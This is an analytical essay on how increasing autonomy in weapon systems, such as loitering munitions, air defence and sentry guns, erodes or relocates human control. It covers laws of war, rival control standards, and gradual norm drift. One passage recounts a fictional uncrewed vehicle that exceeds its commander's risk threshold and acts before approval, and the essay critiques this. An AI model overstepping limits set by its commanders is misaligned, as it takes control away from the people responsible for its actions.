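# How increasing autonomy shifts the boundaries of acceptable human control in weapon systems

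## Autonomy and human control in weapons

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This wording comes from a policy directive that the United States Department of Defense issued in November 2012. International forums still have not agreed on a definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Weapons that fit the US definition existed before the directive. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), these arguably include the Israeli Harpy, a drone that from the early 1990s could detect, attack and destroy enemy radar emitters.

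States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose parties decide by consensus. In these discussions, human control covers what people can decide, foresee, limit and stop about a use of force. It can be exercised through the weapon's design, limits on its use or supervision. States have not agreed on how much control is enough. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the parties agreed in November 2026 to give a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument, but did not settle whether it will be legally binding.

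Armed forces keep changing their weapons. A new version may recognise more kinds of target, search for longer or need fewer approvals, which changes what its operators do. The accepted standard, meaning the least human control that a state or armed force treats as sufficient in its rules or practice, may change as well. A state can also keep its standard and reject the new version.

### Autonomy belongs to functions

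A weapon may have to travel, keep its course, search, recognise and track objects, and strike one. A machine can do any of these tasks without a person, or do some while a person does the rest. In June 2025, Ukraine sent quadcopter drones against airfields deep inside Russia in what it called Operation Spiderweb. According to Just Security, operators still selected the final targets on their screens, but each drone could adjust its own flight path after losing the radio signal, pick out and prioritise targets with onboard computer vision, and detonate on impact. It is more useful to ask which tasks the operators kept than whether the drones were autonomous.

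The critical functions of a weapon system are selecting a target and applying force to it, because together they determine who or what gets hit. A drone that crosses a country unaided and then waits for a person to choose its target is highly autonomous, but not in its critical functions. A radar-seeking weapon from the 1990s performs both functions with fairly crude electronics. The Congressional Research Service explains that the American categories are likewise based on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the technology is.

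Software outside the munition can also perform the critical functions. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Much of today's military software does slightly less than this. A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets, and a human decides. Formally, no critical function has passed to the machine, but how far that is true in practice depends on what the human does with the list.

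### One attack, from planning to impact

Suppose a commander wants to destroy enemy vehicles with a loitering munition, an explosive drone that waits over an area and then dives on a target. Engineers make the first decisions years earlier, when they set what the sensor will treat as a vehicle, how long the munition can stay in the air and whether it will accept an abort command. Testers may or may not discover how it fails. Operators in the field cannot undo most of what is settled at these stages.

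During planning, the commander decides whether to attack, with which weapon and where. Staff draw a boundary on the map, set a time window and check for civilians inside the boundary. They and the commander set most of the limits on the attack at this stage, and they can easily call it off because nobody has launched a weapon.

For a weapon of the Harpy type, the operator's launch is the last human decision. According to *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the peace research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross, the core problem is that something in the surroundings triggers the weapon, so the user does not know or choose the specific target, time or place. The commander has chosen a category of object and an area, but nobody has decided to strike a particular truck outside a particular house at that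 minute.

While the munition searches, an operator with a working radio link can watch its video, shrink the search area or call it back. Jamming the link removes these options and leaves only the limits that the designers and planners built in, such as a timer or a boundary.

When the software finds a match, the operating mode determines whether the operator must confirm the target, has a short interval to veto it, or learns of the strike afterwards. The last chance to intervene is during the dive, when an operator may have a few seconds to abort if the design allows it. Just Security reports that operators of earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, largely piloted it themselves and gave up control only in the dive, though its guidance could keep pursuing a selected target if the link broke. Assessing the damage after impact can help only with the next attack.

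### In, on and out of the loop

A common shorthand classifies weapons by whether a person must approve each attack (human in the loop), can veto an attack that will otherwise proceed (human on the loop), or can do neither (human out of the loop). The Pentagon's terms, which correspond only roughly, are semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous. Its semi-autonomous class includes "fire and forget" missiles, which home in unaided on a target that a human has identified, and weapons that attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected.

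Whether a weapon has a human in the loop or on the loop can change without any change to its hardware. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission cycle by themselves, as having an operator on the loop. Yet in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, the company's chief executive said that the operator must make the final call to engage or abort, which puts the human in the loop. A standing order or a software setting could remove that requirement overnight, and an observer on the ground could not tell from the aircraft's appearance.

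A larger weakness of the label "in the loop" is that it shows where a person stands in the sequence but not what that person can do there. It covers both an operator who has followed a vehicle for an hour and one who has three seconds to assess a coloured box on a screen. The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a US congressional commission in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," because the person who makes the final decision often lacks the time, information or ability to challenge the system's recommendation (*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Military Times, 2026). Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, makes this problem worse.

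Horowitz and Scharre (2015) argue in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* that a fighter pilot has meaningful control even with only seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot knows the target only through sensors and processors, and computers guide the missile. The example is persuasive mainly because, before those seconds begin, the missile has been tested and the pilot has been trained and has some knowledge of who else is in the sky. Without these, the same button press would give the pilot much less control.

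A human's approval of a target can also become outdated before the weapon strikes. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm against a specific formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover, which raises the question of whether the drones may hunt them one by one. The weapon may still formally count as semi-autonomous because a human selected the group, but no human has looked at the individual tanks or at what is now beside them.

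### Three means of control

If the loop label is a poor guide, an observer can look instead at the control measures, which Boulanin and colleagues sort by what they act on.

Some human control measures restrict a weapon's types of target and its task, limit how long and over what area it operates, constrain its effects, and provide for deactivation or a fail-safe. Others require that a force may use the weapon only where there are no civilians, or that it keep civilians out for as long as the operation lasts. The remaining measures govern how the operator and the machine interact, so that a person can supervise the weapon and intervene when necessary.

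These means of control can partly substitute for one another. An autonomous weapon restricted to attacking warships for ten minutes in an empty stretch of sea could have more predictable effects than an attack drone over a city whose operator approves a target every few seconds. Limits that planners set beforehand also keep working when communications are jammed. But they may not suit a situation the planners did not foresee, such as a road that was empty at noon filling with refugees by two o'clock. A supervisor can notice such a change and respond, given clear information and enough time. Boulanin and colleagues therefore call for a combination of controls. They describe its legal purpose as giving the user reasonable certainty about the effects of an attack and the ability to limit them.

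Labels such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" make it hard to track human control across several versions of a weapon. If a manufacturer removed the approval step and halved the search area, the label would reflect only the first change, and it is not obvious whether people would control the weapon less. An observer would need to write down the control parameters, which are the recordable features that define the human role: target types, area, duration, time to intervene, and weapons per operator. Comparing these records requires a measuring scale, which raises further problems.

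### What the law asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to every weapon, autonomous or not. Three of its rules come up often in this debate.

Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

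The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the attacker can expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Commanders have to make this judgement before the attack, using the information they have, and there is no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage.

The duty to take precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

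These duties fall on people. Horowitz and Scharre argue that only humans can follow or break the laws of war, and that a machine can only be their tool. In 2019 the CCW's expert group affirmed that states cannot transfer accountability to machines. Autonomy makes the rules harder to apply because people may have to make decisions earlier. If the last human decision comes at launch, the commander has to judge proportionality in advance for every strike the munition might make in the next hour. The duty to suspend an attack also means little in practice if nobody can communicate with the weapon. But the law sets no numerical limits on time or area.

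### Two rival standards

The older phrase is the American one, "appropriate levels of human judgment". US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon's 2012 directive, updated in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise such judgment over when a weapon uses force. The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because, as the US government explained in a 2018 paper that the Congressional Research Service quotes, the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. Human judgment here means involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. It does not require manual control, and a commander may exercise much of it before launch.

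Article 36, a British organisation named after the treaty provision on legal reviews of new weapons, first used the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on United Kingdom policy. By May 2014 it was a major theme at the CCW. Many who adopted the phrase wanted a ban and expected autonomous weapons to fall short of this standard. Horowitz and Scharre tried to define it. They proposed that operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon, that they have enough information about the target, weapon and context to ensure that the action is lawful, and that design, testing and training give them effective control.

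Supporters of "meaningful human control" disagree about what the phrase adds. Some say it adds no new rule and only describes how to build and use weapons so that people can comply with the existing ones. Others consider it a separate principle, on a par with distinction and proportionality. The two sides disagree about whether anything could still be wrong with a hypothetical autonomous weapon that meets every existing rule. Those who want a separate principle argue that if such a weapon malfunctions and hits the wrong people, perhaps nobody chose that target and so nobody will answer for it. They also argue that weighing civilian lives is a moral judgement people ought to make even if a machine could do it lawfully, and that one fault could send a weapon against many wrong targets. The worry about accountability may be narrower than it sounds, since a commander who launches a weapon knowing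 how it fails is an obvious person to hold responsible. The worry that one fault could cause many wrong strikes is harder to dismiss, because it does not depend on any view about dignity or blame.

"Meaningful" human control suggests a minimum below which a weapon is unacceptable whatever its advantages, while "appropriate" suggests a level that fits the circumstances, which may mean less human involvement when speed is needed. In practice the two standards differ less than the rhetoric suggests, because neither term has an agreed definition. Horowitz and Scharre insist that any usable version of meaningful control must account for how armed forces already use weapons. This is sensible, since few governments would accept a standard that ruled out the missiles fighter pilots already use, but it also means that the standard could change as military practice does.

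### Who notices a change

Changes to the Pentagon's directive are easy to see, partly because the law requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. Within a week Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to ask what safeguards would apply if the revision curtailed commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. In mid-September, after the 90 days had run out, Military Times was still citing the 2023 text.

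In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how US forces choose targets, without public disclosure. Bloomberg journalists obtained the document. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, their report as published by NDTV, quotes a new chapter on the future. The chapter describes a future shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move the human from "in the loop" to "on the loop". The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and a chapter about the future does not prove that practice has changed.

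Even people inside a weapons programme may not notice when the human role changes from one version of a weapon to the next. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). In such a programme, a software update or a new permission in the field could go through without anyone comparing the operator's job before and after. Anyone who did compare would need a standard for judging the change, which might be the previous version, the law, or a limit set in advance.

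## The argument that each step moves the accepted standard of control

An armed force that judges each new version of a weapon only against the version in service may approve every change and still end up with far less human control than it would have accepted at the outset. Campaigners are not alone in worrying about this. The international relations scholars Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, quote a 2011 doctrine note in which the British Ministry of Defence asked whether everyone was already on an "incremental and involuntary journey towards a Terminator-like reality". The worry is easier to assess as a series of steps:

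1. A new version of a weapon takes over a function that a person used to perform.
2. The person's remaining role changes, perhaps from choosing targets to vetoing them.
3. The force uses the weapon this way without serious challenge, and the new role comes to seem appropriate.
4. Reviewers judge the next version against this new role and not against the original one.
5. Small steps therefore add up to a large change that nobody decided on.

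Somebody does decide on every step. What nobody decides on is the total.

### How small steps add up

The argument depends mostly on reviewers comparing each version with the previous one. Suppose the operators of a loitering munition have 60 seconds to veto a strike, and reviewers reject any new version that cuts this time by more than 30 per cent. The second version allows 45 seconds, the third 34, the fourth 25, the fifth 19 and the sixth 14. Every version passes, yet by the sixth the operators have lost more than three quarters of their time. The reviewers would have rejected the third version if they had compared it with the original, or the fourth if they had instead set a minimum of 30 seconds.

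A step can also require little engineering. Bode and Huelss think many existing weapons are arguably only a software update away from greater autonomy. They describe the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun used in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, which has heat and motion sensors and an automatic firing system. In theory it can detect, select and engage a person by itself, though it is unclear how easily its operators could switch it to that mode. If the hardware can already do this, the remaining step may be to permit it, which attracts less attention than introducing a new weapon.

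Small steps add up only if most of them go in the same direction. If one version cut the veto time from 60 seconds to 45 and the next restored it to 60, there would be no overall change. Anyone who makes this argument must explain why armed forces would keep giving up control and rarely take it back. They must also show that reviewers judge each version against the previous one, since a force that checked every version against a written limit would catch the drift.

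### Moved, weakened or newly accepted

People who say that humans are losing control of weapons may mean three different things.

Control moves when a different person exercises it, or when the same person exercises it at a different time. For example, if planners set the target type, area and time limit before launch, and the operator no longer approves each strike, control has moved from the operator to the planners.

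Human control weakens when people are less able to decide, foresee, limit or stop what a weapon does. An assessment of control has to include everyone involved, from the designer to the operator, because one person may gain control that another loses.

The accepted standard falls when a state or armed force comes to accept a degree of control that it would once have rejected.

Each of these can happen without the others. If limits set before launch make up for the loss of a veto, control moves to an earlier stage without weakening. Control can also weaken while the standard stays the same, as the American naval air defence system Aegis shows. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (Bode and Huelss, 2022) describes its four modes. In "semiautomatic" mode, a human operator controls decisions about lethal force. In "casualty" mode, the system operates on the assumption that the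 crew is incapacitated and can fire defensively on its own. If a navy reserves casualty mode for ships whose crews cannot fight, control is weak during the emergency, but the standard for ordinary duty does not change. If crews began using the mode on routine patrols and their superiors allowed it, the standard would fall even though the system itself had not changed.

Evidence for one claim may therefore not settle the others. *Air defence systems set problematic precedents* (Bode, 2021) describes a study of 28 air defence systems by Bode and Tom Watts, which concluded that decades of development and use had incrementally diminished human control in specific situations. This supports the claim that control has weakened at the moment of attack. To show that it has weakened overall, a researcher would also have to count the control that designers and planners gained. Showing that the accepted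 standard has fallen would require knowing what control armed forces considered sufficient before and after.

### Norms that grow out of practice

Bode and Huelss give the most developed account of how a standard could fall without a decision to lower it. They define a norm as a standard of appropriateness, a shared sense of the proper way to do something. Scholars of international relations have mostly studied norms that emerge from public argument, in which campaigners persuade some governments, those governments persuade others, and diplomats eventually write a treaty. Bode and Huelss argue that norms also arise from practices, which are patterned ways of doing things. Engineers, trainers, testers and crews all have such practices, but few of them speak at diplomatic conferences.

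Bode and Huelss also distinguish fundamental norms from procedural ones. Fundamental norms, such as human rights or the rules on the use of force, concern what is morally right, and people outside the armed forces argue about them. Procedural norms, such as efficiency, obedience to orders, survival and defeating the enemy, concern what works inside an organisation. Scholars usually assume that procedures put principles into effect, but Bode and Huelss suggest that procedures can also shape principles. A principle that humans must control the use of force does not specify how long an operator should have to assess a target. The people who design the console or write the drill decide that, and they are thinking mainly about whether the system will work in combat. Once crews everywhere follow the drill, it determines what the principle means in practice.

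Bode and Huelss's main precedent is the American drone programme. Drones protected American troops and promised precise strikes, and Bode and Huelss argue that this military usefulness helped make them legitimate in the eyes of the public. They cite a 2013 poll in which 75 per cent of American voters approved of drone strikes on people and other targets "deemed a threat to the US". They stress that the practice did not amount to customary international law, which requires widespread state practice and a belief that the law demands or permits it. Yet it created a status quo that others found harder to challenge. The example is suggestive, but a single poll cannot show that approval grew because of the practice. Humans also piloted the drones remotely, so the case is more about accepting a new way of killing than about accepting less human control.

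In their 2022 book, Bode and Huelss call this process "silent norm-making" and apply the idea to air defence. They argue that crews of existing systems are already establishing what counts as acceptable control while diplomats discuss meaningful human control as a future rule.

*Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity* (Bode, 2023) distinguishes norms that emerge from designing, training for and operating weapons from norms that governments debate openly. Repeating a practice can make it seem normal, and people may then come to treat it as what ought to be done. Bode found that practice had produced a norm that gives humans a reduced role in specific decisions to use force. In the talks of the CCW's expert group, participants ignored this norm, distanced themselves from it or acknowledged it approvingly, but did not scrutinise it.

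The argument depends on practices going unchallenged, and definitions can help them do so. British doctrine in 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Bode and Huelss say this arguably defines away the problems of nearer-term weapons. A delegation that uses such a definition can oppose autonomous weapons while leaving every system in its own arsenal out of the discussion.

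By 2025 states had agreed on the general principle. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, lists three international texts that commit their supporters to some form of human oversight or interaction: the guiding principles of the CCW expert group, the call to action from a 2023 summit in The Hague on responsible military AI, and an American political declaration. How much oversight is enough remains unclear, and in her view states have been setting the standard through practice. After looking at air defence systems, loitering munitions and decision-support systems, she concludes that a reduced form of control now appears to count as appropriate under the norm. She says this "is not intentional", because various states produced it gradually over decades, and she wants policymakers to make an explicit choice instead.

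The weak point in this account is that it infers what armed forces think appropriate from what they do. A force may regard it as a serious defect that a system's operators have too little time, but keep using the system because it has nothing better. Its officers may also be unaware of the problem. If researchers treat every continuing practice as proof of a norm, no practice could violate one. They need separate evidence of approval, such as training manuals that present the reduced role as adequate, or accident inquiries that find nothing wrong with it. Bode's work on the CCW talks supplies some of this evidence, though silence among diplomats is weaker evidence than a manual.

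### Reliance and the blurring of limits

In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), Elise Annett and James Giordano of the Pentagon's National Defense University arrive at a similar worry by considering the operator's mind. They want developers and commanders to state which of a system's functions are autonomous, within what limits, and how those limits will work in operations. They also argue that Pentagon policy rests on an assessment of the technology that is several years old, and recommend revising the directive on autonomous weapons every two to three years.

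If nobody keeps those limits up to date, the human role can change gradually. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes the sequence. A system begins as an analytic tool that finds patterns and makes recommendations, while people clearly make the decisions. Later it filters the information and ranks the options before anyone sees them. The operator keeps the formal authority to decide but becomes a supervisor with less time to reflect and fewer choices. With still more autonomy, people exercise their authority mainly when they design, program and authorise the system. Responsibility then spreads across designers, commanders and operators, and it becomes harder to say who caused an outcome.

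As a system proves fast and consistent, its users question it less and rely on it more. Commanders in a hurry may also skip the repeated checks that would reveal errors. Annett and Giordano point out that staff who judge the results of an attack with the same data that prompted it may infer success without observing it. They believe that growing autonomy and user compliance together create ideal conditions for "blurring the boundaries, requirements, and parameters" of control.

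Bode and Huelss's theory does not explain why a weapon's use goes unchallenged, but operators' trust in the machine may. An operator who trusts the machine has no reason to complain about having 20 seconds where a predecessor had 40, so the people best placed to object may no longer see a problem. But the essays offer this as reasoning and professional opinion, and report no experiment in which operators' scrutiny declined from one version of a weapon to the next.

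In the second part of *Losing the Loop* (2026), Annett and Giordano concede that risk rises when human engagement weakens, not simply because autonomy rises. They set out five levels of autonomy and argue that as a system moves up them, judgment "shifts" towards design and policy, while deliberation at the point of action diminishes. They think commanders can counter this loss with compulsory checkpoints, clear outputs and records of decisions. On this view, a more autonomous version of a weapon could leave people with as much control as before, provided that the force worked to keep them engaged. The concession leaves the claim that control relocates largely intact, but makes the claim that control weakens depend on what the force does.

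Their own requirements are hard to pin down. In 2025 they wrote that choosing and engaging targets would require immediate human evaluation and approval. In 2026 they defined meaningful involvement as the ability to understand, allow, challenge or override a system's outputs "at the point of decision or through upstream design authority". Read literally, the "or" means that control at the design stage would be enough. They also write that the Pentagon's directive mandates human involvement in all operational engagements of AI-based systems, but its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is looser than that. The essays are short, and it would be unfair to read much into one word. Still, if specialists remember the directive as stricter than it is, they may be slow to notice when practice settles at the looser standard its wording permits.

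### Control through command

Some military researchers think this view of control is mistaken. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can exercise control earlier, and at a higher level, without becoming less responsible. It starts from mission command, the approach to leadership that NATO and many Western armies profess. A commander states the purpose of an operation, the acceptable risk and the desired outcome, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. Few people would say that the commander loses control by not approving their every move.

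Hepworth and colleagues want to treat capable machines similarly. They define meaningful human control as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene, and consider it poorly suited to war. An enemy can jam the link that intervention depends on, and waiting for a person loses the speed that made autonomy attractive. They also deny that delegation leaves a gap in responsibility, because a chain of human decisions always precedes a system's deployment.

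This is a strong objection to measuring control only at the moment of attack. Bode herself accepts part of it. In the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, she says that the choices that determine human control are often made at the design stage, and that people can change only so much once a system is in use. Her observation also shows a limitation of early control, which is that it depends on how well the designers and the commander foresee what will happen.

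The comparison with human subordinates also has limits, which Hepworth and colleagues partly acknowledge. They report that mutual trust, a basic principle of mission command, does not apply to machines, and that shared understanding, commander's intent and disciplined initiative apply only in some contexts. They also foresee that a machine could divide its part of a mission among other machines. A commander's intent would then be translated several times before it led to action.

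Their main illustration, which raises a harder problem, is a fictional story about an uncrewed ground vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. No weapon is involved. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable way round adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message that fails to get through, then takes the detour anyway. When the news arrives, the commander notes that the vehicle has exceeded its risk threshold and approves the detour.

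Hepworth and colleagues present this as disciplined initiative, and for an ambulance it probably is. But the vehicle exceeded the limit when that limit was the commander's only means of control, and approval came afterwards. If the vehicle had been a loitering munition and the 5 per cent limit had marked the edge of a search area, the same behaviour would have endangered people outside that area. Approving such a breach because it turned out well also makes the next one easier to accept, so the example fits the argument about drifting standards. Command before launch can replace supervision during an attack when the machine cannot relax its limits for the sake of the mission. If the machine may reinterpret those limits, the commander has delegated part of the decision about what they are, as well as the execution.

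### Was there ever a higher standard?

A critic may object that armed forces cannot have abandoned human approval of each attack if it was never the general rule. Weapons such as the Harpy have long struck targets that no one approved individually. Bode and Huelss include the CAPTOR, an American naval mine that releases a torpedo, among weapons with automated or autonomous critical functions. Armed forces have widely used anti-personnel mines since the Second World War, and these explode when someone steps on them, without anyone approving the individual attack.

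The history is accurate, and it means that the difference between a remotely piloted drone from one decade and an autonomous munition from the next is not fair evidence of a general decline. But the argument can hold without a universal starting rule if the accepted standard changes between versions of a weapon with the same purpose. It can also apply when an old exception spreads. A navy's acceptance of a mine that attacks submarines in deep water implies very little about whether it would accept a munition that searches a town for vehicles. If officials later cite the mine to justify omitting an approval step for the munition, they have extended the accepted standard to a setting in which it offers much less protection.

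The critic's examples also show that standards can rise even after a practice has been accepted for decades. According to *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Practical Normativity/Normality*, public discussion of anti-personnel mines began only in the 1970s, and a treaty banned them in 1997.

### What pushes a force down the slope

A slippery slope argument has to identify what causes one step to lead to the next. Bode and Huelss suggest several pressures. A weapon supervised from a distance has to send information to a person and wait for a decision, which takes time and exposes the link to interference. A rival that removes this exchange may gain an advantage, and others then feel pressure to follow. States may also adopt autonomy to save money, since machines need no pensions or medical care. Bode and Huelss cite an estimate that the US Department of Veterans Affairs spent $213 billion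 on medical and disability payments for the "War on Terror" between 2001 and 2016.

Some of these pressures affect human control more than others. The cost of caring for veterans is a reason to keep soldiers off the battlefield, but remotely piloted weapons already do that, so it is no particular reason to remove a remote operator's veto. Speed and jamming are reasons to remove it. They also explain why steps might go mostly one way, because a force whose enemy has a faster weapon or better jammer has a reason to shorten human involvement and hardly ever a reason to lengthen it.

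Bode and Huelss also identify pressures against this shift. Armed forces are built around control, and many officers dislike giving it up. The United States has cancelled autonomous weapon programmes after considerable investment, and Bode and Huelss cite a 2007 study that found "a cultural disinclination to turn attack decisions over to software algorithms". Public opposition can also be effective. Their book recounts how states banned blinding laser weapons before these became fully operational, whereas they regulated submarines and banned chemical weapons only after using them in war.

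The slippery slope therefore has a mechanism, but people can resist it. It is debatable how much reassurance the bans on landmines and blinding lasers offer, because governments could identify each of those weapons and forbid it entirely. Autonomy is a function that can be added to many different weapons, sometimes through an update, so it is much less clear what a ban would forbid. The slow response to mines is also a poor precedent for software that a manufacturer can revise every few weeks.

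### No sharp boundary does not mean no limit

Another objection concerns vagueness. If 60 seconds is enough time for an operator to assess a target, then 59 seconds is surely enough too, and so is 58. Repeating this reasoning leads to the conclusion that zero seconds is enough. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap, because removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap.

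The conclusion is plainly false, so the reasoning must contain an error, though philosophers disagree about where. A minute with a clear picture and a working abort command may give an operator real control over a particular strike, while half a second does not, even though nobody can identify the exact second at which control fails.

A limit on autonomy can be reasonable even if there is no natural place to draw it. Opponents of autonomy may argue that without a natural stopping point, accepting any autonomy means accepting all of it. Supporters may argue that because every line is arbitrary, no particular weapon can be over it. Both arguments would apply equally to speed limits. A government sets a limit of 50 kilometres an hour because drivers and police need a number within a reasonable range, not because it believes that 51 is deadly and 49 is harmless.

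Those who warn of drift can accept that there is a limit to acceptable change, even if it is vague. Their argument requires only that reviewers who look at one small change at a time are likely to pass the limit without noticing. The vagueness is then a reason to set a numerical limit in advance, but a single number would not be enough. If a force guaranteed its operators 30 seconds for each veto but doubled the number of weapons each operator supervised, it would respect the limit and still reduce their control.

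### What would prove each claim wrong

The claim that control relocates would be wrong about a given weapon if records showed that the same people made the same decisions at the same points in successive versions. It would also be wrong if a decision had disappeared. For example, if operators used to check for civilians just before a strike, and a new version dropped that check without designers or planners adding anything in its place, nobody would have acquired the control that the operators lost.

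Refuting the claim that control weakens would require showing that the people responsible for the new version can foresee, limit and stop its attacks at least as well as before. Testers could give crews of both versions the same mistaken target and count how many catch the error in time, then check how well commanders predicted where each version would strike. A shorter veto time alone would not prove that control had weakened, since other controls might compensate for it.

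The claim that the accepted standard of control falls would be wrong if a military kept rejecting or withdrawing versions of a weapon that did not meet its earlier requirements. It would also be strong evidence against the claim if reviewers routinely compared new versions with the original or with a fixed limit, or if an old manual showed that the military already accepted the supposedly new human role as sufficient. An official assurance that a human remains in the loop would not refute the claim. An unchanged rule would not refute it either, because people can come to interpret a word like "appropriate" more loosely.

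The claim that nobody decided to lower the standard needs a separate check. If the minutes of a review showed that officials had compared the latest version of the system with the first, understood how much control the operators had lost and approved the difference, the standard would have fallen through a decision that those officials could be asked to defend.

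## How to compare human control across generations of weapons

A claim that people have lost control over a weapon compares at least two versions of it, so it requires the same facts about each. Labels are a poor starting point because, as Hepworth and colleagues note, there is no accepted benchmark even for deciding whether a weapon is fully autonomous. It is better to decide which changes count as a new version, choose what to compare it with, and record the same features of the human role each time before asking whether control has increased or decreased.

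### What counts as a new generation

A generation is a version of a weapon whose hardware, software, operating mode or permitted use changes the human role. Model names do not reliably identify generations, because a manufacturer may keep the old name when a bigger battery lets a munition search for twice as long, or choose a new one when only the launch tube has changed.

Outsiders notice hardware changes most easily, because a new sensor or aerial shows up in photographs and a software change does not. A sentry gun that already selects targets by itself but waits for a person to authorise the shot might need only a software upgrade to fire unaided, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the report of an expert meeting held by the International Committee of the Red Cross.

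Enabling a new mode may not require an upgrade. The ICRC lists several weapons that can attack either autonomously or by remote control, including the Israeli loitering munition Harop and the South Korean sentry gun Super aEgis II. If an army used such a weapon only by remote control for five years and then authorised the autonomous mode, a new generation would begin on the date of authorisation.

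A force can also permit wider use of a weapon without changing the weapon or its modes. For example, it might buy a munition to attack radars in open desert and later allow its use near towns, where the people planning an attack would have to consider civilians. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, criticises the debate on autonomous weapons for concentrating on the platform and its capabilities and neglecting the human responsibility to decide on a particular use.

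Some weapons change mode during a mission. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes "sliding autonomy", in which a system moves back and forth between needing human input and operating without it, depending on the task, the surroundings, and legal and policy constraints. A researcher should record each mode and the conditions for switching, and start a new generation when those conditions change rather than at each switch. For example, a new generation would begin if a munition that used to return home after losing its radio link were permitted to continue searching. In doubtful cases it is safer to treat the two versions as separate, since an unnecessary row in the record does little harm and merging them can hide a change.

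### Choosing the baseline

Comparing each version of a weapon with the previous one shows which update changed the human role, and comparing the latest version with the first shows how far the role has changed in total. To judge whether the remaining control is enough, a reviewer needs to compare the latest version with a fixed standard.

A reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one will miss cumulative change, as with the veto time that shrank from 60 seconds to 14 in steps that each passed review. If each of five updates enlarges the permitted search area by 50 per cent, the final area will be 7.6 times the original, though no reviewer will have seen an increase of more than half. The pattern is harder to spot when one update shortens the veto time, the next adds munitions and another enlarges the search area, because reviewers see a different kind of change each time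 and nobody sees a trend.

The first version can also be a misleading baseline. It may have been a prototype never used in combat, and a researcher can make the decline in control look steep by choosing where the series begins. The first version may also have given people too little control. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control*, raise the open question of how far current practice should shape expectations for the future, given that human control over existing weapons is already limited.

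For a fixed standard, a reviewer could start from the conditions that the roboticist Noel Sharkey proposed on behalf of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which he chaired. According to Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, a commander or operator should:

- be fully aware of the situation in the target area when starting a specific attack;
- be able to notice and react to anything that has changed since the planning stage;
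- take an active mental part in the attack;
- have enough time to deliberate about the targets and the likely harm;
- have a means of stopping the attack quickly.

These conditions contain no numbers, so a researcher has to decide before seeing the data how many seconds are enough. Otherwise it is tempting to set the threshold to match the latest version. The conditions are also strict enough that a Harpy-type weapon, whose operator makes the last decision at launch, fails several of them, and so would a successor that searched for twice as long. A pass-or-fail test would therefore show no difference between the two. This is a good reason to make all three comparisons, which need hardly any more data than one.

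### Recording the control parameters

The table combines overlapping lists of control parameters from Boulanin and colleagues and from the ICRC. Its last two columns are only a general guide because countries differ in what they publish.

| Parameter | What to record | Possible evidence | What often stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target types | Objects or people the weapon may attack, and the signals it recognises them by | Manuals, test reports, captured weapons | The library of target signatures |
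| Area | Area that one authorisation covers | Range figures, strike locations | Boundaries in mission orders |
| Duration | How long the weapon may search after the last human decision | Endurance figures, flight tests | Time limits in mission orders |
| Effects | Warhead and number of munitions per authorisation | Data sheets, wreckage, damage surveys | Detailed effects data |
| Environment | Whether civilians may be present, and how the force keeps them out | Doctrine, public warnings, imagery | Rules of engagement |
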